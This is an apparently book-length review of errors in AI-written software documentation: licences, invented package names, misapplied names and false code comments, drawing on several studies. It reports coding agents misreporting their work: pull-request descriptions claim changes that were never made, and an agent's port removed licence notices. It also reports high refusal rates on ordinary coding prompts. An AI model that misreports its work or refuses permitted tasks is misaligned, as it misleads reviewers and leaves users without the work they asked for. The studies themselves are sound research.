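Redis, a widely used database, was available for years under a BSD licence. In March 2024 its developers announced that version 7.4 and later would offer a choice of two other licences, with conditions aimed at companies that sell the database as a hosted service. In May 2025 they added a third choice for version 8, the AGPL, a copyleft licence. Documentation that gives the licence as BSD is therefore correct for version 7.2 but not for version 8.

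As with outdated version numbers, a model that relies on memory may keep giving a project's old licence after it has changed. An agent that searches can make the same mistake if it finds a page about an older version. A licence claim is safe only if it names the version, because a new licence doesn't normally withdraw the permission that came with earlier releases. A correction that simply replaces "BSD" with "AGPL" would be wrong for anyone who still runs version 7.2.

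Small projects change their licences as well. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 337 licence discussions from GitHub projects that use language models. About 30% were about changing an existing licence, and 58% were about adding a first one. Of 84 discussions about datasets on Hugging Face, 43% were about changes. These are percentages of discussions, not of projects, but each completed change can leave an outdated licence statement in a README, a package registry or a model's training data.

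### The right licence with the wrong terms

A README can name the right licence but describe its terms incorrectly. It might say that MIT-licensed code can be used without any conditions, when the licence requires copies to keep the copyright and permission notice. It might also say that the GPL forbids commercial use, when the GPL lets anyone sell copies as long as the buyers get the source code and the same rights.

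No study has counted such sentences in READMEs, but Wang and colleagues tested a related skill, interpreting the licences themselves. They gave models the full text of 124 open-source licences and 16 licences written specially for AI models. For each text, the model had to identify which of 23 terms it contained, such as distribution or commercial use, and decide whether the licence meant that users can, cannot or must do what each term describes. The researchers' system, LiAgent, then looked for contradictions in the answers and had the model reread the text up to three times.

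With DeepSeek-V3, LiAgent found 88% of the terms in the open-source licences, and 13% of the terms it reported were wrong. With GPT-4o, it found 83%, and 9% of those it reported were wrong. LiDetector, an earlier tool for finding licence terms, found 81%, and 29% of those it reported were wrong. The reference answers for the open-source licences came from TLDRLegal, a website that summarises licences in plain language, so some of the errors may be disagreements with its summaries. Even so, at these rates a summary that lists ten terms would often contain a mistake, although the model had the whole licence to read.

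Wang and colleagues also changed single terms in the licences, such as "can" to "cannot", to see whether models would read the altered text correctly. The scores barely changed. With DeepSeek-V3, LiAgent's share of terms found fell from 88% to 86%, and its share of wrong terms rose from 13% to 14%. This is weaker evidence of correct reading than it seems, because each altered licence differs from the original in only one term, while the score covers all of them. A model could miss many of the alterations and lose only a few points. A model that recognises the opening of the MIT licence might still recite the usual terms and overlook a clause that the author has added.

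Agents can break licence terms as well as misstate them. *An AI agent ported our codebase from Python to Rust*, by Ombredanne, describes an agent's port of ScanCode Toolkit, a licence scanner, in early 2026. Ombredanne, the toolkit's lead maintainer, says the port broke four duties under ScanCode's Apache 2.0 licence: to retain the NOTICE file, preserve licence and copyright headers, note changes to modified files, and not reuse the project's name without permission. After the maintainers contacted them, the port's developers partly corrected the NOTICE file and the name, but did not restore the headers or record the changes.

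The agent had also removed the notices of dozens of other projects whose code ScanCode includes. The port's documentation described it as an independent rewrite, only inspired by ScanCode. Ombredanne disputes this and calls the port a mechanical translation. The article gives only the maintainers' side. If their account is right, the false statement about the code's origin did more harm than a wrong licence name would have, because it implied that there were no earlier authors to credit.

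### Confusing the code's licence with that of a model or dataset

Many programs now download an AI model when they start. The program, the model and the model's training data can each have a different licence, but a README often gives one licence for all three, which may be correct only for the code.

Some licences for AI models, such as Llama 2 and the OpenRAIL family, restrict how people may use the model. They commonly require applications to pass on these restrictions, even if their own code has another licence. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced 362,424 links between models and the GitHub repositories that use them. Only 0.4% of the repositories that used a model with an AI-specific licence had one themselves, and 91.1% of all the repositories had a permissive licence. By the paper's rules, 35.5% of the links broke a licence condition.

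That rate depends heavily on the rules used to judge whether licences are compatible. It fell to 3.2% when the researchers applied a European Union compatibility table that does not cover the special terms of AI licences, and to 1.1% when they used a table from an earlier study.

Wang and colleagues used a strict standard and found a licence conflict in 52% of 68,778 chains of software, models and datasets. They counted an MIT program that uses an Apache 2.0 model as a conflict, because the two licences differ on patents and attribution, and they also counted missing licences. They reported 60 conflicts to active projects. Developers confirmed 11, denied 9 and had not answered the other 40. Most of the confirmed cases were MIT projects that used a model with an AI-specific licence, and two were Apache 2.0 projects that used models whose licence forbids commercial use.

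Both papers compare the licences that projects declare but don't examine what the READMEs claim about the models, so they show only how often a README with a single licence line could mislead readers. That risk is common, though, and a language model trained on these repositories was trained on many permissive labels for software that includes a more restrictively licensed model.

### Checking one licence line

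Suppose that trackfold, the invented program from the start, now comes with a small AI model that recognises place names. A language model has rewritten the licence section of the README:

> trackfold and its place-name model use the MIT licence (see LICENSE). You can put them in any product without conditions.

The check begins with the LICENSE file, which contains the GPL, version 3. The package metadata still lists MIT, so two places list MIT and one lists the GPL, but the project's history shows that the GPL is correct. The maintainer replaced the licence text at version 2.0 and explained the decision in the release notes, but forgot to update the metadata. The source file headers also give the GPL, except in one file that the maintainer copied from an Apache 2.0 project, which has to keep its original notice. The place-name model is licensed separately on Hugging Face under CC BY-NC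 4.0, which forbids commercial use.

| Part of the line | Result | What it could cost a user who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| trackfold uses MIT | True until version 2.0, false since | A company that ships version 2 inside a closed product has to release the product's source code under the GPL or take trackfold out |
| The model uses MIT | False: non-commercial use only | A company has to replace the model or negotiate with its owner |
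| See LICENSE | The file exists but contradicts the line | Little, if the user opens it |
| No conditions | False under any of these licences | A user who deletes the notices loses the licence's protection until they are back in place |

Restoring a deleted notice takes minutes, but removing a library from a finished product can take longer than the 30 days after a complaint that GPL version 3 allows for fixing a first violation. Some disputes reach court. Jewitt and colleagues cite a 2024 ruling in which a French appeal court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages for breaking the GPL.

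The mistake about the model may be the hardest to repair. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* estimates that changing the application's licence would resolve 86.4% of the violations between models and repositories. That change would not help here, because no licence on trackfold's code can permit commercial use of a non-commercial model. Wang and colleagues add that replacing a model is often impractical once the rest of a program depends on it.

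If the LICENSE file were missing, a careful user would have to ask the maintainer which licence applies and wait for an answer before distributing anything. A README that names the GPL when the licence is MIT wouldn't put any user in breach, but the project would lose some users because companies that avoid copyleft code wouldn't use it.

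## Wrong names: packages, file formats and technical terms

Two of the four errors in the first trackfold README are wrong names. `trackfold-cli` is an invented name, because no such package exists. FIT is a misapplied name. The format is real, and many sports watches record in it, but trackfold can't read it. A name can also be outdated, as `--gap` would be if the maintainer renamed the option to `--min-distance` and the README still used the old name.

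Readers can catch an invented package by searching the registry, and they can usually find a renamed option in the release notes. A misapplied name is harder to catch because it is a real name and seems correct when the reader looks it up. Researchers have concentrated on invented packages, which a program can count by the million and which attackers can exploit by publishing malware under the invented name.

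### Invented packages in the models of 2023 and 2024

A package is a bundle of code that a programmer can install with one command, such as `pip install` for PyPI, the Python registry, or `npm install` for npm, the JavaScript registry. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study of invented packages, *We Have a Package for You!*, and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave 16 models two sets of programming tasks. One set came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the other from the descriptions of popular packages. Fourteen models did the tasks in both Python and JavaScript, and two did them only in Python, which produced 576,000 code samples in total.

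The researchers collected package names in three ways. They searched the output for install commands, asked the model that wrote each code sample which packages the sample needed, and asked the same model which packages the original task needed. Only 7% of the output contained an install command, so most names must have come from the two questions. A name counted as invented if it was missing from the 10 January 2024 lists of all PyPI and npm packages. Invented names that somebody had already registered counted as real, so the results are minimum estimates.

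Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all versions of GPT, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, and the best open model, a small version of DeepSeek, had 13.63%. All the models did worse on topics and packages that had become popular in the past year.

Many of the invented names recurred when a prompt was repeated. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Restricting the models to their most probable words did not make invented names less common, which suggests that the recurring names were likely outputs rather than accidents of random sampling. Different models seldom invented the same name, and 81% of the distinct names each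 came from only one model.

### Invented packages in 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same tasks to five newer models in April 2026. The models could not search the web or consult a registry. Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements, then checked them against the live registries in November 2026. He used two methods for each registry and two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

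| Model | Invented, Python | Invented, JavaScript | Invented, both languages | Answers with an invented package | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

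The first three columns of percentages are shares of package mentions. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, mostly because it refused or returned no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts. Without those refusals, its rate per answer is about 3.1%, the third highest.

The open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, now does about as well as the commercial ones. Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are at the level of the commercial models of 2024. The two studies used the same prompts, but the comparison is loose because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their package names by asking the models for them, while Churilov took them from the models' answers. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them. All five models already have stronger successors, and a coding agent that can query PyPI should do better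 than any of these figures.

Small models still invent far more packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters. Counting modules that come with Python as invented packages would have raised the rate to 32.3%. Letting the models retrieve information before answering reduced the 24.7% rate to 11.5%.

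Package names in the Go language are usually web addresses, so a model has to get the whole address right. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) examined the packages that small models named in shell commands and reports that more than half of the github.com addresses did not exist. The models often chose a real site but got the rest of the address wrong.

In all these tests the model chose the package. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) separates such natural hallucinations from induced ones, in which the user's request already contains a fictional name. Induced errors matter for documentation because an author may ask for a usage guide to a package whose name they have misremembered. When Dasu and colleagues tested this, the models caught misspelled names of real packages 86% of the time but accepted correctly spelled fictional names 94% of the time. One model, MiniMax-M3, described the nonexistent `@secure-io/sanitize`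 as a lightweight library from Microsoft. The false attribution makes the package seem safe to install without checking.

### The huggingface-cli case

Users of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, used to run its command-line tool by typing `huggingface-cli`. The tool comes in a package named `huggingface_hub`. Language models often confused the two names and generated the instruction `pip install huggingface-cli`, although PyPI had no package of that name.

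In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado describes uploading an empty package under a name invented by AI to see who would install it. The upload was in December 2023, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024). The package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Security scanners download new packages automatically, so Lanyado also uploaded a package with a nonsense name to estimate the scanners' share of downloads, and called the 30,000 downloads authentic.

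That number measures downloads, not how many people a model misled. One automated build can install the same package many times, and a person may have copied the command from a colleague. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure of over 15,000 and notes that the cause of the downloads is unclear.

By February 2024 the false command was in the installation instructions of GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project, whose README has since been corrected. Lanyado also found that several other large companies used or recommended the package in their repositories. Nobody has shown that a language model wrote the GraphTranslator line. A person who knew the command could easily have assumed that the package had the same name. Willison (2024), in a post also titled *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, gets the correct package's name wrong, writing `huggingface[cli]`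 instead of `huggingface_hub[cli]`.

Documentation written by people contains similar mistakes. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the documentation of the database library MikroORM in July 2025 and typing `npx mikro-orm-esm`. The `npx` command runs a JavaScript tool and offers to download it if it is missing. npm had no package called `mikro-orm-esm`, so anybody could have registered the name. Eriksen does not blame a language model for the error.

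In a later case, a model invented the name of an npm package, `react-codeshift`. Eriksen, who works at the security company Aikido, found the name in 237 GitHub repositories and registered it in January 2026. Eriksen explains in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that people had copied, forked and translated instruction files for coding agents without checking the name. Aikido traces it to a single commit of 47 generated files and thinks it combines two real package names, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

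### Real names in the wrong place

The command `huggingface-cli` was real but was wrongly used as a package name. This mistake is easy to make in Python because a package and the module imported from it can have different names. For example, programmers install the image library OpenCV as `opencv-python` but import it as `cv2`, so `pip install cv2` in a README is wrong even though `import cv2` is right.

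Differences between import names and package names can also mislead researchers. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted many correct import statements as invented packages. Fixing this and some smaller problems lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth and shortened the list of names that all five models invented to 104. Four of these are JavaScript module names such as `@ember/service`, which are real but come inside the main Ember package, so users can't install them separately. Another 54 differ by one character from the name of a registered package.

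Churilov suggests that several companies' models make the same mistake because they learned from tutorials that call a package by its module name or an informal name. If so, further training at one company would not correct the others' models.

A shortened package name can be correct in a configuration file but unsafe in an install command. ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, has a plugin whose package name is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. ESLint configuration files can refer to the plugin as `unused-imports`, but using that short name in an install command requests a different package, which contained malware. OSV's *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)* (2025), a record in a public database of software vulnerabilities, advises treating any computer with that package installed as fully compromised.

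### Functions and parameters

A model can name the right package but invent a function or parameter in it. If a README includes a call to `trackfold.merge_all()` and the package has no such function, Python stops with an error when a user runs the call. Passing an invented parameter, such as `smooth=True` to a function that doesn't accept it, also causes an error.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues' rate of 8.1% to 40% of responses combines missing modules, missing functions and wrong arguments. It comes from three sets of Python tasks and six models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and small open-weight models such as Gemma 2 2B. The researchers classified failures by the type of error Python reported. One type, TypeError, also occurs when a real function receives the wrong kind of data, so the rate probably includes some ordinary programming mistakes. The tasks also required the models to use libraries,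 so the rate is for code where such errors are likely.

These errors are in code that somebody can run, but the same invented function mentioned in the text of a README causes no failure until a reader tries to use it.

### Names that have been replaced

In 2025 Hugging Face renamed the `huggingface-cli` command to `hf`, and for a time both names worked. Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* (2025) lists other changes in the October release: `InferenceClient` replaced `InferenceApi`, `hf_xet` replaced `hf_transfer`, and the `Repository` class was removed.

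A deprecated name is an old one that still works, but that the developers advise against using and may remove. A README that uses it is out of date, but its instructions become false only when the developers remove the name. For example, the Python data library pandas deprecated the `append` method of its tables in 2022 and removed it a year later in version 2.0, so instructions that use it work in version 1.5 but fail in version 2.0.

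Models learn old names from old text, just as they learn old version numbers, and programmers are slow to update their code. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of deprecated uses. It also cites a finding that GPT-3.5 chose a deprecated function in 37.4% of its predictions. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so that figure should not be applied to current models.

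Stating the version in the request does not fully solve the problem. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) summarises VersiCode, a test covering 300 libraries and 2,207 versions. GPT-4o scored more than 50 points lower on VersiCode's version-specific tasks than on standard coding tests. Search doesn't always help either. In a case from *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a coding assistant that could search the internet failed a task that required computing a Bessel function, a standard function in physics. The right name was `torch.special.i0`, or `scipy.special.i0` for PyTorch versions that predate the `torch.special` module.

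### Invented references

Documentation sometimes cites the paper that introduced an algorithm or a dataset, and models invent these references too. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to write academic paragraphs with reference lists. The models had no search tools. A script looked up 17,443 references in two scholarly databases and compared titles, authors, years and places of publication.

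The script confirmed the highest share of references, 47.5%, when Claude Sonnet wrote a survey of earlier research. In software engineering and computer science, it confirmed only 13.2% of 2,926 references across all models and types of request. The script could not determine whether many of the unconfirmed references were real or invented. When the researchers checked 35 of these by hand, 16 were invented, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear.

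The models did much worse when asked for recent papers. The share of Claude Sonnet's references that could be confirmed fell from 38.1% to 11.9% when the prompt set a range of publication years, usually about the last five. The models nearly always gave dates inside the range, so the references looked as if they met the request. The script checked only whether a publication existed, so a real paper on the wrong algorithm would have counted as confirmed, although in a README it would be a misapplied name.

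### File formats and terms with more than one meaning

People often use one name for several things involved in a file format. The extension is the ending of the file name. A container is a format that packages other data, such as a film's pictures and sound, and the encoding determines how that data becomes bytes. A program also needs a library that can read that combination. The sentences below are made up, but the differences they show between formats, libraries or terms are real.

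| Sentence in a README | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| "The player supports MP4, so it can play any `.mp4` file." | MP4 is a container. The video inside may use H.264, AV1 or another encoding, and the player needs a decoder for each. |
| "The importer uses xlrd 2.0 to read `.xlsx` files." | Since version 2.0, xlrd reads only the older Excel format, `.xls`. |
| "Settings follow YAML 1.2. We load them with PyYAML." | PyYAML follows version 1.1, which reads an unquoted `NO` as "false". Norway's country code therefore turns into "false". |
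| "trackfold opens any `.fit` file." | Garmin's activity files end in `.fit`, but so do some astronomical images in the unrelated FITS format. |
| "Turn on SSE to encrypt stored files." | In cloud storage, SSE is server-side encryption. In a project where it stands for server-sent events, the option sends live updates to a browser. |

A model that writes from memory is at risk of making all of these errors because the names it confuses occur close together in its training text. Pages about `.xls` usually mention `.xlsx`, and for years tutorials correctly used xlrd to read both.

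In a well-known real case, ChatGPT told people to create an account on Soundslice, a website for interactive sheet music, and import ASCII tablature to hear it played. ASCII tablature is guitar music written with ordinary typed characters, and Soundslice couldn't import it. In 2025 the company's co-founder Adrian Holovaty noticed that people were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing tablature to the site's scanner, which turns pictures of printed music into notation that users can play back. The company decided to build the importer, which made ChatGPT's claim true. Few projects can correct a format error by adding support for the format, and trackfold's maintainer would have to write a FIT reader to do so.

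Mozilla had a related problem with MDN, its widely used reference for web developers. In 2023 it added an AI Explain button, which generated explanations of the code examples on a page. Developers complained that some explanations were wrong, and Mozilla soon withdrew the button but kept AI Help, a separate tool for answering questions. The complaints were about the explanations in general, not confused terms specifically. Cases like these show that such errors reach users, but not how often models confuse formats or terms.

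### Why a wrong real name is harder to find

A program can check whether `trackfold-cli` exists by looking it up on PyPI, which returns a "not found" response, without knowing anything about trackfold. Models can do some of this checking themselves. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular names were valid Python packages, three were right more than 75% of the time, even about names the models themselves had invented.

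The lookup no longer catches an invented name once somebody registers it. In *Package Hallucinations* (2025), a shorter account of their study, Spracklen and colleagues warn that an attacker can also add a convincing README and project page. Registration of invented names seems uncommon so far. Of 2,282 names invented by the models in Churilov's study, people had registered 25 about six months later. At least one of the 25 contained malware, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware.

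A reader who suspects a misapplied name and looks it up will be reassured, because the name is real: xlrd is on PyPI, and the FIT format has a published specification. To find the error, the reader has to know what the project does with the file, which usually means reading the code or trying an example. Opening an `.xlsx` file with xlrd 2.0 at least produces an error message. The YAML mistake may not, in which case the program starts normally with the wrong setting for Norway.

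## Wrong descriptions of what code does

Documentation can misdescribe code even when every name in it is real and current. A comment might state that trackfold's `merge` function stops with an error when a GPS file is empty, although the function skips the file.

Researchers have measured such errors mostly in comments and other short texts that each belong to one piece of code. A commit message summarises one recorded change to a project and sometimes gives the reason for it. A review comment points out a problem in a change that a programmer has proposed. An API description explains how to use a function or class that a library offers to other programs. (API stands for application programming interface.)

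### Comments on Java methods in 2024

For years, researchers judged generated comments mainly by how closely they resembled human ones. A common score, BLEU, counts the word sequences that two texts share. Adding "not" to a correct comment reverses its meaning but hardly changes its BLEU score. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) instead judged comments by whether they contained any false statement about what the code does or what its developers intended.

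The researchers took 180 public methods, which are functions that other code can call, from well-known Java projects. They chose the methods with the longest human-written comments from files in which developers had once fixed a bug. They gave three models the code of each method without its comment, and each model wrote a new one. The models were GPT-4, the open model StarCoder, and a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that the paper calls GPT-3. Kang then compared each of the 540 new comments with the human original, the method's code, and the other methods it calls.

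At least half of StarCoder's comments contained a false statement, as did about a third of GPT-3.5 Turbo's and a fifth of GPT-4's. The error rate per claim must be lower, because a single false statement was enough for a comment to count and long comments tend to describe several inputs and special cases. If GPT-4's comments made eight claims each and the errors were independent, the paper's figure of 18% per comment would correspond to about 2.5% per claim.

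These numbers are uncertain. Kang's co-author labelled only a subset of the comments, and Kang's labels matched the verdict the two agreed on after discussion in 87% of the cases they examined. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 39 of the 180 comments were too ambiguous to label with confidence. With only 180 comments per model, chance could also move GPT-4's rate by about six percentage points in either direction.

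Choosing methods with long comments and showing the models only the method probably raised the error rates. But the projects are famous, so the models may have seen some of the original comments in training, which would have lowered the rates. All three models are now several generations old.

### Four kinds of false comment

Kang and colleagues sorted GPT-3.5 Turbo's false comments into four types.

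| Type | What the generated comment claimed | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong intent | A setting for 7z archives accepts any compression method in the library's list | The developers support only four of the methods |
| Nonexistent reference | `getOptions` returns everything added with the `addOption` method | The relevant classes have no `addOption` method |
| Missing context | The returned object includes its start and end positions in the source code | The object's class, which the model did not see, has no such fields |
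| Plain misreading | The method throws an exception if the shape parameter is not positive | The method returns NaN, a special value that means "not a number" |

In the NaN case, the code given to the model sets the result to NaN if `a` is zero or less, but the generated comment describes an exception. The model did correctly identify `a` as the shape parameter of a gamma distribution. Throwing an exception is a common way to reject bad input in Java, so this may be another case of a model describing the usual behaviour instead of the behaviour in the file. A programmer who trusts the comment will write code to catch an exception that is never thrown, and the NaN will spread through later calculations.

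Missing context and misreading the code were the two more common types of error. Both produce wrong claims about what the code does, so running it can often expose them. Kang and colleagues took this approach after nine existing detection methods failed to separate accurate comments from inaccurate ones.

### The same model with far fewer reported errors

Guelman, Leal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments*, tested the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and rated only 2.7% of its comments "entirely incorrect". The model documented 142 classes and 273 methods from Spring Boot, Spring Framework and Guava, three popular Java projects. All the code was in files that developers had created after the model's training cutoff, so the model could not have memorised the comments. (The study also includes GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but people graded only GPT-3.5 Turbo.)

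Two graders compared each generated comment with the original and agreed on a score:

| Score | Meaning | Share of 415 comments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Equivalent to the original, or better | 58.8% |
| 3 | Mostly correct, needs minor changes | 21.4% |
| 2 | Somewhat usable, needs major revision | 17.1% |
| 1 | Entirely incorrect | 2.7% |

The top group includes the 27.7% of comments that the graders preferred to the originals.

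This result is compatible with an error in a third of comments, because the two studies counted different things. A comment with one false sentence among several true ones counts as inaccurate in the 2024 study but could score 2 or 3 here. A comment can also score low without containing an error. One correctly explained that a method reverses an array but scored 3 because it left out a remark about efficiency. The error rate would be 41% if every comment below the top score contained a false statement, and 2.7% if only those with the lowest score did. The true figure is probably between the two. Guelman and colleagues also sampled at random, without favouring methods with long comments.

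The study also gives a rough human error rate. Before the test, the graders read the original comments and replaced the 6% that either of them considered inaccurate. That rate is far below the one-third that Kang and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the code and the checking differed. The original comments also came from carefully maintained projects, and those in an ordinary company's code may well be worse.

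### Commit messages and review comments

A model that writes about a code change usually gets only a diff, which lists the removed and added lines with a few unchanged lines around them. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, trained three small models further on human-written examples, then gave them diffs from public projects. The models were CCT5 (220 million parameters), Qwen2.5 (seven billion) and Llama 3.1 (eight billion). Each wrote 264 review comments and 268 commit messages.

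Two annotators sorted all 1,596 texts. They first checked whether each text meant the same as the human-written one. If it didn't, they counted it as a hallucination when it clearly departed from the diff, the task or its own logic. They marked it "unsure" when judging this required facts about the project that the diff didn't show.

| Text and model | Hallucination, all kinds | Conflict with the diff | Unsure |
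|---|---|---|---|
| Review comments, CCT5 | 47.0% | 26.5% | 22.0% |
| Review comments, Llama 3.1 | 46.2% | 23.9% | 41.3% |
| Review comments, Qwen2.5 | 42.8% | 24.6% | 43.2% |
| Commit messages, CCT5 | 19.5% | 17.2% | 5.6% |
| Commit messages, Llama 3.1 | 21.6% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Commit messages, Qwen2.5 | 14.2% | 13.1% | 15.3% |

The paper's abstract rounds these results to about 50% of reviews and 20% of commit messages. The 50% includes reviews that failed in ways other than factual error. About one in six outputs from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 was not a review, for example "This is a temporary fix." CCT5 often contradicted itself, and one generated review recommended testing that a value is both a `dict` and not a `dict`.

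The column for conflicts with the diff is the closest to a factual error rate. In one such case, a model suggested trimming spaces from a string with `Trim()`, which the new code already did. In another, the change added support for protocol versions below 3, but the generated commit message described a fix for version 3. For commit messages, this column also includes statements about things that don't appear in the diff, and some of those statements may be true.

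Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between the tasks to code review being harder than writing commit messages. A commit message mostly restates what the diff shows, while a reviewer has to find a problem, and whether one exists often depends on code outside the diff. The annotators also accepted commit messages that left out the reason for a change, so a model could skip the hardest part. But most of the gap comes from reviews that were off-task, illogical or copied from the input, and conflicts with the diff account for less than a third of it.

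The true rate for reviews is very uncertain because the "unsure" group is large. For Llama 3.1, between 24% and 65% of reviews could be false, depending on how many of the undecided ones were wrong. The annotators found the sorting difficult, and in their second practice round they agreed only moderately on reviews and less well on commit messages. They settled their differences by discussion before labelling the rest.

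Liu and colleagues left out commercial models because of the cost, and chose these three because they had the best BLEU scores. BLEU turned out to be a poor guide to accuracy, since CCT5 had both the highest BLEU score on reviews and the highest hallucination rate.

### API descriptions and answers from product documentation

API descriptions are a good test of what a model remembers, because the most popular libraries appear often in its training text. In *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge*, Kou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o describe 48 APIs from Java, Android, Kotlin and TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Across three styles of prompt, with no other source, 90.4% to 93.2% of its statements were correct.

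The researchers' own system, AutoDoc, scored 96.2% when two of them checked the statements by hand, counting partly correct ones as wrong. AutoDoc finds relevant answers on Stack Overflow, uses GPT-4o first to extract facts from them and then to check whether each fact comes from the post, and merges the facts into one description.

AutoDoc's descriptions averaged 21 statements and 0.8 errors. With the most accurate prompt, GPT-4o alone averaged about 34 statements and 2.3 errors per description. AutoDoc therefore makes fewer errors per description partly because it writes less. In a sample of ten APIs, AutoDoc's descriptions omitted 83% of the correct statements that GPT-4o wrote with that prompt.

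AutoDoc was less accurate on less popular APIs, as the theory about rarely mentioned facts predicts. Its statements were 99.1% correct for the most popular APIs and 91.1% correct for the least popular. The least popular third of the APIs accounted for only about a fifth of all statements but, going by the published averages, about half of the errors.

Kou and colleagues traced the causes of all 38 errors:

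- Nineteen had no basis in any post. One was a `delete()` method for Java's `LinkedList` class, which has no such method.
- Fourteen misrepresented a correct post. From an answer about MP3 files, GPT-4o concluded that Android's MediaPlayer accepts any audio file.
- Five repeated a mistake that was already in the post.

AutoDoc's descriptions have a section for each of seven kinds of information, such as performance and alternatives. When the search found no useful post for a section, the final step sometimes filled that section from memory, which is how `delete()` came to be included.

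A model can use official documentation badly, even though it is a more reliable source than forum posts. De Souza, Nikolaev and Koponen (2025), in *Generative AI for Technical Writing*, tested a chatbot inside Nokia that searches the documentation of Network as Code, a product that lets programs control network features such as bandwidth. Three models answered 12 requests at two settings for randomness, which produced 72 answers, some of them whole documentation pages.

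A professional technical writer checked every answer for errors and deducted points from a perfect score of 1. The writer took off 0.25 for a flaw that caused no real confusion, 0.5 for a seriously misleading one, and 0.75 for one that could harm the company's image, such as a missing privacy reminder. GPT-4's answers averaged above 0.75, GPT-3.5 Turbo's above 0.5, and those of Mistral 7B, a small open model, below 0.5.

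These scores can't be turned into an error rate, because an answer that scored 0.5 could have one misleading statement or two trivial flaws, and some penalties were for omissions. The study also relied on one writer and one product. Scoring by severity is still valuable, because the other studies count a wrong default the same as a harmless slip.

De Souza and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the answers, and in one case it penalized an omission that the technical writer did not. GPT-4 had been asked for code that attaches a device to a network slice, a reserved part of a network. The technical writer scored its answer 1.0. The GPT-4 grader called the same answer correct but gave it 0.25, a score meant for major errors, because the answer did not mention that the slice must already be active.

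### Whether newer models make fewer errors

The clearest sign of progress is still the 2024 study, in which half of StarCoder's comments contained a false statement, compared with a fifth of GPT-4's. Models have become much better at reading code since then, so the error rate for descriptions of a single method has probably fallen further. But later studies count different things, so their results can't be used to measure the drop.

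*LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation* (Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models on tutorials for PyMedPhys, a medical physics library. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.63 out of 5 for accuracy and GPT-5 nano 3.55, while two Llama models scored just over 3. Other language models gave these scores, so the scores show which documents models prefer but are little help in estimating how many statements are false. The hallucination scores are even harder to use because the paper's formula and text conflict. Under the formula, a higher score means more invented content, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest score, but the text says it has a low hallucination rate.

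*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse. Five coding agents had written both the changes and the descriptions. In 1.7% of the pull requests, the description was seriously inconsistent with the change. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin.

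The 1.7% figure comes from an automatic score based on three checks: whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, whether the agent changed the types of file the description mentions, and whether the wording fits the kind of task. A description with the NaN mistake would pass all three. The score also found only 55% of the clear mismatches that people had identified in a test set of 600. The figures therefore don't show that errors have fallen from 20% to 1.7%.

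Gong and colleagues classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was a claim about a change that the agent had not made. They advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that an agent sometimes wrote the description before doing the work, then never finished it.

Other evidence from 2026 gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. *HalluJudge* (2026), which uses data from Atlassian's software projects, still describes review comments with no basis in the code as a significant obstacle to automated review, and misstatements were common in DoGBench too. The 2026 rates of invented package names are less relevant here because they depend more on what a model remembers than on how well it reads code. Churilov also ran the Claude models without extended thinking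 and GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting, so the results may understate what the newer models can do.

### What more code fixes and what it cannot fix

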